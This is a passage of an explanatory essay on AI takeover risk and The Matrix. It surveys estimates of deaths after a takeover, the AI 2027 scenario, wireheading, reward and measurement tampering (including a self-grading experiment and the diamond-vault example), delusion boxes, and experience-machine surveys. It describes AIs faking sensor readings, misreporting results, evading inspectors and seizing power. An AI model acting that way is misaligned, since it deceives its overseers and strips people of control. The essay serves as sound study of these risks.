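Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Recent progress has made the first step look much more likely, but treating it as certain raises the original estimate only to about 8%. Most of the disagreement is about whether good behaviour is hard to train and whether failures would grow until nobody could correct them. More pessimistic researchers object to the method itself, because people tend to be too reluctant to give each step a high probability, and multiplying six such estimates makes the total too low.

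Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that capability turns into power so directly. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation depends mostly on how fast people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

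In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor objected to treating AI as something like a separate species. If they are right, a misaligned AI would have to work through banks, suppliers and armies that people run, and would meet delays and refusals everywhere. Christiano would presumably answer that it could recruit or deceive some of those people. The break-ins of 2026 partly support both sides. The agents got into real organisations without anyone's cooperation, but those organisations had weak computer security, which people know how to improve. Kapoor and colleagues want much more of this kind of resilience, and regard alignment as only one defence among several.

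Other people think the greater danger is what humans will do with AI. A terrorist could use AI to help make a biological weapon even if nothing had gone wrong in the AI's training. Gray Swan lists both chemical and biological misuse and loss of control as catastrophic risks. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn about concentrated power. Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse, and AI that did their jobs would remove that check. A perfectly obedient AI would solve the misalignment problem, but it would also be useful to a dictator. This worry is the closest in the field to the older stories of false worlds, in which humans were usually in charge.

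The critic Amber Sinha thinks the usual language hides such questions. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that both talk of rogue synthetic minds and utopian hype about AI misdirect public concern and distort policy. The essay opens with President Trump telling the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. He was describing a rivalry between humans, which also matters to the misalignment argument because companies and governments in a race have less time to find out what goals their systems have learned.

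### The Matrix scenario and the misalignment argument

The table compares the Matrix scenario with a takeover by a misaligned AI.

| | Matrix scenario | Misalignment argument |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Energy from human bodies | Whatever goal training produced, which may have nothing to do with people |
| Role of humans | Power source and prisoners | Supervisors to get around, and perhaps helpers for a while |
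| Need for a war | The machines win one before the story begins | None, though fighting is possible |
| Role of deception | Keeps the captives docile after the machines have won | Hides what the AI is doing until people can no longer correct it |
| Result for humans | Alive, in pods, in a false 1999 | Loss of control, with survival left open |

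## Would an AI that had taken over kill people, ignore them or keep them?

People could lose control to an AI and survive, as billions do in *The Matrix*. Researchers who take the risk of a takeover seriously disagree about how likely survival would be. They mostly accept that an AI in full control would gain something by getting rid of people, but disagree about how much it would gain and whether it would care enough about people to spare them.

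### Why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

Nate Soares argued in a 2023 essay that an AI that had taken over would kill people. He assumed that the AI can do what it likes with the Earth, that more energy and material would help it reach its goals, and that it doesn't care about people either way. He quoted Yudkowsky's well-known remark that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

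The least convincing part of the argument is that an AI would kill people for their atoms. Soares notes that living things contain energy, and recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. Ordinary solar panels covering the same area would collect that much in about two months.

Even without wanting to hurt anyone, an AI could endanger people more through the industry it builds than through the fuel it burns. People use about 19 terawatts of energy, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the Sun. If an industry of robots building robots started at today's level of energy use, ran on fusion and doubled every year, its waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight after about 13 years. Most of the Earth would become too hot to live on before then. An AI that instead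 surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would freeze the Earth.

Soares also expects an AI to see humans as a source of possible competition. Humans who had built one superintelligence might build another with different goals, and he thinks killing everybody would be easier than guarding against that forever. Another participant in the discussion replied that an AI this powerful could easily assign several superintelligent guards to every human.

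On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer a common objection in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* Horses survived the arrival of the car, but their numbers fell by more than 80% from a peak around 1910. The same fall today would leave about 1.6 billion people. Some of the remaining horses were still useful, and people kept others out of affection. The analogy is loose, since people decided how many horses to breed, while no AI decides how many children people have. But it illustrates Yudkowsky and Soares's view that once an AI had no work for people to do, human survival would depend on whether the AI was fond of people.

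Soares's conclusion follows easily enough from his assumptions. His critics mostly attack the assumption that an AI would be indifferent, which Soares believes but has said the essay wasn't meant to prove.

### The price of sparing humanity

In a reply to the essay, Paul Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people.

Sparing people would hinder an AI mainly by delaying it. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies keep moving out of reach, and an AI that wanted as many of them as possible would lose a few by waiting. The region that a spacecraft leaving today could ever reach has a radius of about 16 billion light years. Waiting a year shrinks the radius by about one light year and the volume by about one part in five billion. Christiano thinks that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI by closer to a month than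 a year, which would reduce the loss to about one part in 60 billion.

Keeping people alive would take so little of an AI's resources that even slight concern for them might be enough. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that humanity would happily spend more than that on many things, including respect for gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks AI systems will probably have messy preferences too, and that there are many ways for one to care slightly about the civilisation that made it.

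Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from a similar calculation. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that had enclosed the Sun would have to give up that share of its energy to let sunlight reach us. He compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could spare it, but he has no reason to hand it over. The two calculations don't really conflict, because an AI would be likely to make even a small sacrifice only if it wanted to keep us alive, and Yudkowsky thinks it wouldn't.

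An AI might also spare people so that it could trade with others who value them. It might meet aliens who want living humans or scans of their brains. Some researchers also suggest acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each do what the other would want because each has worked out that the other is reasoning the same way. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, considers trade a slightly stronger reason than kindness to expect an AI to spare people. Soares accepts that an AI might trade brain scans to aliens, but he finds the more exotic kinds of trade implausible and doesn't think people have such trades in mind when they ask why an AI would kill them.

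Guive Assadi has a more down-to-earth argument, which Daniel Filan summarised in episode *50* (2026) of his podcast AXRP. If there are many AIs with different aims, they will want something like property rights so that they can trade. Each can also expect better AIs to replace it eventually, so killing obsolete humans and taking their property would set a precedent that could later be used against it. Filan's guest, the forecaster Eli Lifland, objected that intelligence has limits, so at some point the leading AIs would have no successors to fear. Filan replied that reaching those limits might take a very long time. The argument also depends on there being several AIs of roughly equal power, and Lifland thinks a fast takeover might leave only one or two.

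### Would caring a little be enough?

A reader of Greenblatt's work argued that an AI could care slightly about people and still devote no resources to them. In the reader's example, someone who likes peaches a hundred times as much as apples buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. If sparing the Earth meant giving up one galaxy, that would be a tiny share of what the AI will own, but it would also be a hundred billion stars that the AI may prefer to use for something else.

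Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources however rich it became. He thinks this is a natural way to care about somebody who already exists. Few people would kill everyone on Earth in exchange for an extra galaxy, even if they thought galaxies were very valuable. But humans acquired that reluctance over millions of years of living together, and nobody knows whether training gives an AI anything like it.

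An AI might also care about the wrong thing. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI's training data includes the idea of free people getting what they want, but they call caring about us in the right way "a narrow target". Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a bit about something resembling humans. He expects such an AI to make an improved version of us, which he doesn't count as our survival. Similarly, a person who wanted to preserve nature but hated animal suffering might redesign the animals.

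This seems to be a better objection than the one about peaches. An AI with a preference too weak to justify giving up a galaxy may still satisfy it with a small building full of artificial people, which would take fewer resources and cause less trouble than a planet of real ones.

### Killing in order to win

An AI that would spare people once it was in control might still kill them while taking over. Christiano considers this a more likely cause of mass death than pure indifference. An AI with no rivals would lose almost nothing by taking an extra month to protect people, but if several AIs are at war, one that stops to protect people could lose everything to one that doesn't. A weaker AI might also threaten people to make them back down, or start a pandemic because it can't be sure of controlling them any other way.

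Greenblatt points out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, because killing many people makes others resist. One reader objected that coup leaders need a population to rule, which an AI wouldn't. Greenblatt replied that a ruler who lives off mineral wealth doesn't need many citizens either, and that an AI which could gradually gain power would gain little from a massacre along the way.

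It would also be hard to kill everyone. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* reports that this was a common argument among forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest in predicting disasters. Even a global nuclear war would probably leave many people alive. However, an AI could send drones to hunt down survivors, which nobody would be doing after a nuclear war.

John Clark Levin, another of Greenblatt's critics, thinks an AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. If the oceans started to heat up, he argues, people would fight back, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares this to plane accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers. But humanity is spread over a planet, while a plane's passengers are all in the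 same crash, so an outcome in between is more plausible for humanity.

### What the estimates mean

In 2025 Greenblatt used these arguments to make rough estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guessed that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He counted only takeovers that gave the AIs effectively all power, and excluded power that they bought from humans in deals they mostly kept. He defined extinction as the death of every human within 300 years because of the takeover.

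He treats the causes of death separately:

- **Industry.** He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that a slight reason is enough. Multiplied, these give about 70%. After allowing for AIs that care more than slightly or don't want to expand quickly, he is left with a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.
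- **Malice or meddling.** There is perhaps an 8% chance that the AI actively wants to kill many people or do something equivalent to them, and a 4% chance that this leads to extinction.
- **The takeover itself.** If industry doesn't finish people off, the struggle for power kills about a quarter of them on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

The three chances of extinction add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds another 26 percentage points, bringing the expected share of people killed to about half.

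The result depends heavily on the 85%, which nobody knows how to measure. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes who shared much of Greenblatt's reasoning put that number at no more than 10 or 15%. Multiplying that by the same 80% gives about a 10% chance that slight concern saves people from the AI's industry.

Christiano gave about the same number as Greenblatt but for a different question. He thought there was about a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. Levin expected about 89% of people to die in a takeover, a figure he derived from a wider forecast about superintelligence. That forecast gave a 29% chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant in a zoo, a 63% chance that fewer than 1% of people die, and an 8% chance of something in between. To reach 89%, one has to leave out the 63% and assume that about half of humanity dies in the middle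 group. Leaving out the 63% assumes that no takeover happens in any outcome with few deaths, which excludes the bloodless takeovers that Greenblatt considers possible.

These estimates, like those of how likely a takeover is, are judgements rather than measurements. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and doubts that moderate disagreements about them should change what anyone does, since a takeover would be a disaster even if everybody lived. Still, the estimates count against treating extinction as a certain result of takeover. They also imply a fair chance that the victors would keep humans alive, as the film claims, though for different reasons.

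### How *AI 2027* ends

The best-known detailed story of a takeover is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by a small group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project, including Lifland. It has two endings. In the one the group thought more likely, a US company keeps racing against China despite signs that its AI is misaligned. The American and Chinese AIs secretly make a deal and hand over to a joint successor, Consensus-1.

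By late 2029, robots do nearly all the work. Most people live on a luxurious basic income and enjoy what the text calls "hyper-entertainment", while leaders lead in name only. This part of the story is the most like *The Matrix*, because people are comfortable and wrong about what the AI intends. But their comfort is temporary, they still live in the real world, and they know that the AIs could overpower them.

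In mid-2030, Consensus-1 decides that the remaining humans are in the way of its factories. It infects almost everyone with biological weapons and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains for study or possible revival, and a footnote says that "arguably" only a few people have actually died.

The human-like creatures appear after that. They are bioengineered, and the text says they are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in something like offices all day, watch readouts of what is going on and excitedly approve of everything, which satisfies some of the drives of Agent-4, one of the AIs whose interests Consensus-1 serves. Consensus-1 has killed the people and replaced them with creatures that are easier to please, much as Soares feared.

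*My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that killing everyone would be much harder than the scenario suggests. A world with such advanced technology would also have better defences, but the scenario gives them to only one side. This is a good point if people control their own defences. In the scenario, however, they have already let the AIs into the military and the government, so they may have no defences that the AIs didn't help to build.

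The ending is also darker than some of its authors expected. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone below 50%, and that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote it. He doesn't think an AI would need many resources to move everyone to Antarctica, for example, while it boiled the oceans.

### Alive but not free

Antarctica would be a kind of reserve. Greenblatt's version is a shelter, where people could stay alive even after the AI had destroyed all life outside. In both, people would know what had happened to them. They might want to rebel, but that wouldn't matter much if they had no weapons and each of them had several superintelligent guards.

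Pets are a little different because their owners want something from them. *Living with AGI* discusses a future in which people survive only as "tightly managed pets or biological insurance". A pet has to be docile, but people made dogs docile by breeding them for thousands of years, without deceiving them. An AI that wanted human pets could do the same, faster. The drawback is that breeding would change what people are, as it did with the wolves that became corgis.

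The outcome closest to the Matrix would be an AI keeping brain scans of people. Greenblatt estimates that running people as computer programs might take about a trillionth of an AI's resources, compared with less than a billionth for preserving the Earth. An AI that cared about people only very slightly might therefore choose the scans, though the people would be dead unless it ran the scans. Running them would require some sort of simulated world for the people to live in, but the AI could tell them it was simulated.

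| Outcome | Is there a false world? | What use are the people? | Do they have to be docile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Matrix* | Yes | Energy | Yes, because they can still resist |
| Reserve or shelter | No | None | Not if guards are cheap |
| Pets | No | Company or amusement | Yes, by breeding or training |
| Brain scans | Simulated, but not necessarily false | Perhaps something to trade | No, because the AI controls the computer |
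| Creatures in *AI 2027* | No | Approval | Yes, by design |

An elaborate deception makes the most sense for a captor who fears the captives and can't change them. The machines in the film are in that position, but a superintelligence that had decisively won would probably have easier ways to keep order. It might still deceive people out of a strange sort of kindness, if it cared about their happiness and thought the truth would upset them.

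Under Greenblatt's definition, people would also count as dead if an AI rewired their brains so that they approved of it, because they would no longer be the same people in any way that mattered. He counts brain scanning as death too if the person wouldn't have accepted it on reflection. Most of the captives in *The Matrix* would probably count as alive, since the machines deceive them but leave their characters and wishes intact.

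Survival could also be worse than death. Researchers use the term s-risk for the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. Greenblatt mentions that an AI could mistreat people to threaten somebody else who cares about them, though he thinks active motives to harm people are unlikely. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* offers a future AI reasons to preserve humanity. A commenter worried that such appeals might replace a risk of extinction with a risk of suffering, because an AI with a reason to keep people alive doesn't necessarily have a reason to give them lives worth living. Greenblatt's figure of 50% doesn't include people who survive in that condition.

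## Could an AI built to please people trap them in a false world?

An AI could also harm people while trying to please them. If its developers gave it the goal of making people happy, it might find it easier to change what people experience than how they live. Of the dangers researchers discuss, this is the closest to the Matrix scenario, and it doesn't require a war or any use for human bodies.

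### Instructions that go wrong

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI achieves the goal its programmers gave it but in a way that defeats their intentions. In his examples, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Bostrom adds that it might be more efficient for the AI to copy people's minds onto a computer and replay a minute of bliss for ever.

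The electrodes come from a real 1954 experiment, in which rats that could stimulate their own pleasure centres kept doing so instead of looking for food (Africa and Ting, 2025, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*). Researchers now use "wireheading" to mean that a person or machine stimulates or tampers with a reward signal directly instead of achieving what the signal stands for.

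More careful wording helps less than one might expect. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes a wish for immortality from the Open-Source Wish Project, whose members tried to write wishes that nobody could twist. The wish is over 200 words long and defines "year" and "day" by an international standard, but it still allows the wisher to spend ten days in a row in agony.

Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence might know what its programmers meant. But its goal would be to make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind, so it would have no reason to act on that knowledge. Current language models make his examples look dated because they usually interpret requests sensibly, and don't suggest brain surgery when someone asks to be cheered up. The underlying problem remains, though, because developers shape a model's goals with scores as well as words, and a score doesn't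 specify what its designers meant by it.

### Three ways to raise a score

Suppose a government gives an AI $10,000 a year for each citizen and scores it on an annual survey, in which people rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The average is now 6. The AI has three plans:

- Spend all the money on housing, medicine and shorter commutes, which raises the average to 7.
- Connect everyone to a pleasant simulation for $4,000 each, which raises it to 9.5.
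- Alter the survey results, which costs almost nothing and raises it to 10.

An AI that cared only about the score would choose the third plan. A database would record 10 while people's lives stayed at 6, and nobody would end up in a false world.

A simulation becomes useful to the AI only once the government has secured the survey, so that the score depends on how people really feel. Even then, drugs or electrodes would probably be easier than building a convincing world. The AI would need a simulation only if its rules also banned drugs and brain surgery and required people to judge their lives in the ordinary way. So something like the Matrix is most likely if designers close nearly every other loophole but fail to rule out simulation.

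They could try to close that loophole too, by using inspectors. Suppose the inspectors discover a hidden simulation with probability *q*, and the AI's score falls to 0 when they do. The simulation's average score is then 9.5 × (1 − *q*), which is still above 7 as long as *q* is below about 26%. The AI also has $6,000 per person left over, which it can spend on avoiding the inspectors.

The AI would also have to hide the truth from the people inside the simulation, since most would presumably give it lower ratings if they found out. This motive explains the film's simulation better than using people as batteries does, because an unconscious person still gives off heat but can't report being satisfied.

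Africa and Ting proved a general version of the argument. They set the highest possible reward at 1 and assumed that honest work earns at most some smaller amount, *r*, while tampering is always possible and earns 1. An AI that works honestly for one round therefore gives up at least 1 − *r*. In the survey example, if scores run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, *r* is 0.7 and the AI gives up 0.3. Caring about the future makes no difference, because the AI can tamper in every later round whatever it does now. The proof leaves out inspectors and assumes tampering never fails.

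They then tested the idea on two small language models, which did short tasks and graded their own work. In one condition, the grade each model gave itself was also its reward. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised news articles under this rule, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed at about 0.05. With an outside measure as the reward, both figures were about 0.20.

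The result is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because the researchers let the models grade their own work, so the models didn't need to discover a way to tamper with the grades. The models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when the grades had no effect on the reward, compared with 0.92 when they did, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. In arithmetic, where right and wrong are clear, the overconfidence disappeared when the grades didn't affect the reward. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its arithmetic grades when they did count but still got about three quarters of the sums right, which shows that an AI can do its job and still misreport its results.

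### What the guard sees on the monitors

Developers can't ask people how they feel about everything an AI does, so they judge much of its work through cameras, tests and reports. An AI can then earn approval by making the footage, test results and reports look good. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI manipulating several measurements at once to create the illusion of a good result.

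The best-known example is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a paper from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. It describes an imaginary vault that holds a diamond and has so many locks, sensors and machines that no human can operate it, so an AI does. For each possible sequence of actions, one part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show. People have rated many such videos, and the AI carries out the sequence whose predicted video they would rate highest.

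Some sequences stop the thief, while others let the thief take the diamond and leave a fake, or stick a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. If the video looks the same, the plan gets the same rating, so the AI has no reason to prefer the honest one. This can happen without the AI wanting to deceive anyone, because the search picks what looks best. Christiano and colleagues warn that, on a larger scale, an AI could tamper with cameras "so they show happy humans regardless of what's really happening".

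The owner could install more cameras, including some that watch the other cameras. The three researchers favour this but don't want to rely on it, because a clever enough plan might still defeat it and because they dislike having to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

They would rather ask the AI what happened. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, it must in some sense know that somebody tampered with the camera. So they suggest training another part of the AI, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can grade its answers in simple cases they understand, and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder ones.

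Two reporters would get full marks: one that reports what the AI knows, and one that reports what a human would believe after watching the video. They disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the owner most needs the truth. Mistakes in the marking favor the second reporter. If the humans mark 10,000 answers and get 50 wrong, the honest reporter scores 99.5%, while the one that imitates humans repeats their mistakes and scores 100%.

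In 2021 the centre was optimistic about making significant progress on this within a year. Two years later Roger and colleagues, at Redwood Research, wrote a version of the vault in a few lines of code so that people could measure progress. One program is meant to protect a diamond and another to steal it, while three checks look for something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as one, and the word "Diamond" in the list of contents. In one example, the thief takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the guard's code has rewritten the other two checks so that they always pass. The team's detection methods did better than simple ones on most of their four sets of examples, but were far from perfect. The researchers wrote the tampering into the examples, so the results don't show how often an AI would try it.

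*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if the feedback is never wrong. The paper gives the example of an AI that reads measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they can't mark that answer directly.

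The word "certain" matters here because the theorem doesn't show that dishonest reporters are common, and training might produce an honest one most of the time. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that look at more than behaviour. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an attempt to tell a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only seems to, by checking whether the AI reached its prediction through its usual internal process. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that separates facts from claims about what a person would say. Its explanations would have to improve its predictions during training, which would penalise explanations that only sound plausible. The method could still miss anything the predictor can't put into words.

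In this version, the guard watching the monitors is in Neo's position. Everyone else still lives in the real world, which may be getting worse while the reports improve. This deception takes much less work than a Matrix, because the AI has to fake only what a few supervisors look at. It is also closer to what AI systems already do when they cheat on tests, so it seems more likely.

### The AI that deceives itself

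An AI might also put itself in a false world. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an AI change its own observations before it receives them. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the simplest case, an AI that alters its reward sensor so that it always reads 1, a perfect score, whatever happens outside.

Ring and Orseau argued that three of the four kinds of AI they considered would use the box. An AI that seeks reward gets a reward of 1 every time with the box and less than 1 on average without it. An AI that seeks a goal can use the box to make its observations show that it has reached the goal. An AI that tries to predict its observations benefits because the box is more predictable than the world, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains. The exception is an AI that seeks knowledge, which has little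 to learn from observations it has chosen itself. Ring and Orseau wrote these arguments in formal notation, but *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that they are not complete proofs.

An AI in a delusion box could still be dangerous, because it would have a reason to protect the box. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody unplugs it, it can expect about 100 years of perfect reward. Reducing that chance to 0.01% would give it about 10,000 years. An AI that cared about the distant future might therefore try to take control of its power supply, and of anyone who could cut it off, even though it had no other interest in the world. The people outside would get nothing from its reward, and it would have no need to deceive them once they were powerless.

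*Model-based Utility Functions* offers one remedy, which is to define the AI's goal in terms of its model of the world rather than its sensor readings. Such an AI would refuse to use the box or falsify the survey because it could predict that doing so would change only the readings. But it might still choose the simulation, since people in a pleasant simulation really are having pleasant experiences. To rule that out, somebody has to decide whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel.

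### Is a pleasant false world bad for the people in it?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. He reminded readers, "All the time you would be floating in a tank" (quoted in Rowland, 2017, *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*). Nozick expected most readers to refuse. He argued that people want to do things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and somebody floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine would confine them to a world that other humans had made up.

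If he was right, hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself, is false. An AI that gave everyone a blissful simulation could then make their lives worse without them ever noticing.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives an example that doesn't involve a machine. A businessman is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. Another has the same experiences, but everyone around him is pretending for their own gain. Most people think the second man's life is worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* mentions a reply to such comparisons by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. They argue that a life in touch with reality does more good for other people, and that we may confuse this with its being better for the person who lives it.

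Cypher, who bargains for a way back into the Matrix, takes the other side. After nine years of gruel and orders in the real world, he has decided that "ignorance is bliss". He kills friends as part of the bargain, but his wish to return is easier to defend. He isn't a good test of Nozick's argument, though, because his real life is miserable and Nozick asked readers to put aside comparisons with a life of torture. The film also adds a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with pleasure, since the machines running the simulation are conquerors. In the version of the thought experiment that Nozick published in 1989, friendly aliens provide the experience machines.

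David Chalmers defends life in simulations on different grounds from Cypher's. In *Reality+* (2022), he argues that the things in a simulation are real and that people can live meaningful lives there. He has doubts about Nozick's machine because its experiences are programmed in advance, so the user doesn't really choose or achieve anything. The Matrix is better in this respect because its inhabitants make their own decisions. When they fall in love, it is usually with another human in another pod. On Chalmers's view, most of what they value in their lives is real. This doesn't excuse the machines for imprisoning them and lying about it. The argument also wouldn't help someone whose AI had surrounded them with convincing imitations of people.

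### What people say they would choose

Later philosophers have surveyed people about Nozick's thought experiment, which he didn't do himself. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, a large majority of students who answered Nozick's original question preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment, such as worrying that the machine might not work.

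Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question in 2010. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a visitor tells you that your whole life has been a computer program, apologises for the mix-up, and asks whether you would like to leave. De Brigard told some of his students nothing about their real lives, and told others that they were really in a maximum-security prison or were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

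Weijers tried to avoid favouring either side. He asked students to advise a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half much more. Rowland then gave people nearly the same story, except that Boris would be equally happy either way. In Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*, people decided whether to enter a machine themselves. Some first learned that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own.

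| Study | Choice | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2013 | Enter Nozick's machine? | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Leave the machine for an unknown life? | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Leave it for prison? | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Leave it for wealth in Monaco? | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, 2013 | Boris, happier in the machine | 77 | 45% |
| Rowland, 2017 | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 90% |
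| Weijers, 2018 | Enter a machine alone? | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Enter after family and friends have gone? | 101 | 32% |

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has. He still holds this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). His figures are rough because each group had only 24 people, which gives a result of 54% a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. But Basil Smith later put a similar question to a more varied sample in two countries, and 71% wanted to stay in the machine, compared with 59% for De Brigard's most similar version, which stressed that life outside would be quite different.

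Status quo bias can't fully explain these choices, though. Cypher's case is close to the prison version, in which only 13% chose reality. That share rose to 50% when reality meant life in Monaco. Rowland takes this to mean that people value both pleasure and reality, and will give up some reality for enough pleasure. His own result supports this, since a large majority chose reality when pleasure was equal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But he did ask them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference.

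People also seem to value reality largely for the other people in it. The share who chose reality fell by 26 points when their families and friends had already left. Weijers also found that people were more likely to enter the machine if they were interested in virtual reality or had recently felt depressed, but he called this analysis "fishing" because he tested so many traits. Professional philosophers are more confident. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77% of 1,642 philosophers would refuse the machine and 13% would enter.

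These answers come from a questionnaire about an imaginary machine, and small changes in wording affect them greatly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the share of people who said they would accept rose from 29% to 53% when Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven offered a pill instead of a machine, although the pill changes how people feel, not what they perceive.

If an AI needs people's approval, when it asks matters more than the exact survey percentages. Most people would refuse if it asked before connecting them to a simulation, but many would stay if it connected them first and asked afterwards. A rule that the AI must satisfy the people it serves would therefore not protect them unless the AI also had to ask before changing anything. The surveys also suggest that the rebels in *The Matrix* would struggle to find recruits, even among people who believed them.

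### A universe for each person

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has proposed simulated worlds as a solution to a problem in AI safety. Even if researchers could find out exactly what every person values, they would still have to combine those values into one set of goals for an AI, and people want incompatible things. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Under Yampolskiy's proposal, a superintelligence would give each person a simulated universe and adjust it to what that person wants, so it would not need to combine people's values.

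The universes could be dangerous or unfair if their owners liked them that way. Someone could be a king or a slave. People could visit each other's universes or share one, and "divorce" if they stopped getting on. They could also undo actions they regretted. They might live as computer copies of themselves, or keep their bodies while robots looked after them. Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be desirable for them to "forget" that they were in a simulation, so that they didn't come to feel that nothing outside their own minds was real.

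He claims that the arrangement would be better for everyone except people who want others to be worse off. That seems too strong, because many ordinary wishes are about other people. Suppose a mother wants her son to visit every week and he wants to be left alone. In separate universes, he gets his solitude and she gets weekly visits from a simulated son. She believes her wish has come true, but it hasn't, and if asked in advance, she might well have said that a copy was no use to her. The proposal resolves the conflict only if she wanted only the experience of his visits. Somebody who wants to end poverty or protect wild animals in the real world has the same problem.

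Forgetting also undermines consent. A person who agrees to enter and then forgets can't change their mind, because they don't know there is anything to leave. Children born inside would never have agreed to enter. The AI could wake people every few years and ask them again, as Nozick's 1974 machine let people out every two years to choose their next experiences. But if everyone they knew was inside a machine, many would probably go back because they would have no company outside, as the people in Weijers's last survey chose to.

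Yampolskiy acknowledges that people with extreme views might attack other people's universes or the real world that supports them, and that a superintelligence would have to act as the "operating system" of that real world and allocate its resources. He expects the real world to be easier to secure with most people gone from it, but hardly anyone would be left there to notice if the superintelligence went wrong. He argues that a failure of the AI running one universe would harm only that universe. However, a failure of the AI running the computers would affect everybody. He also assumes that AI can learn people's values accurately, which sets aside wireheading and perverse instantiation, failures that might lead an AI to put people in universes even though they never wanted one.

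The simulation in Yampolskiy's plan would serve the person inside it, not the machines as in *The Matrix*. Users would enter by choice and get a world made to suit them, while the film's captives all have to live in the same 1999, though they have one another for company. Otherwise the two arrangements could look much alike, with robots tending the bodies, a machine in charge of the real world, and people who don't remember how they got there. A user who had forgotten agreeing to enter could not tell which of the two they were in.

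## Could people become passive without being imprisoned?

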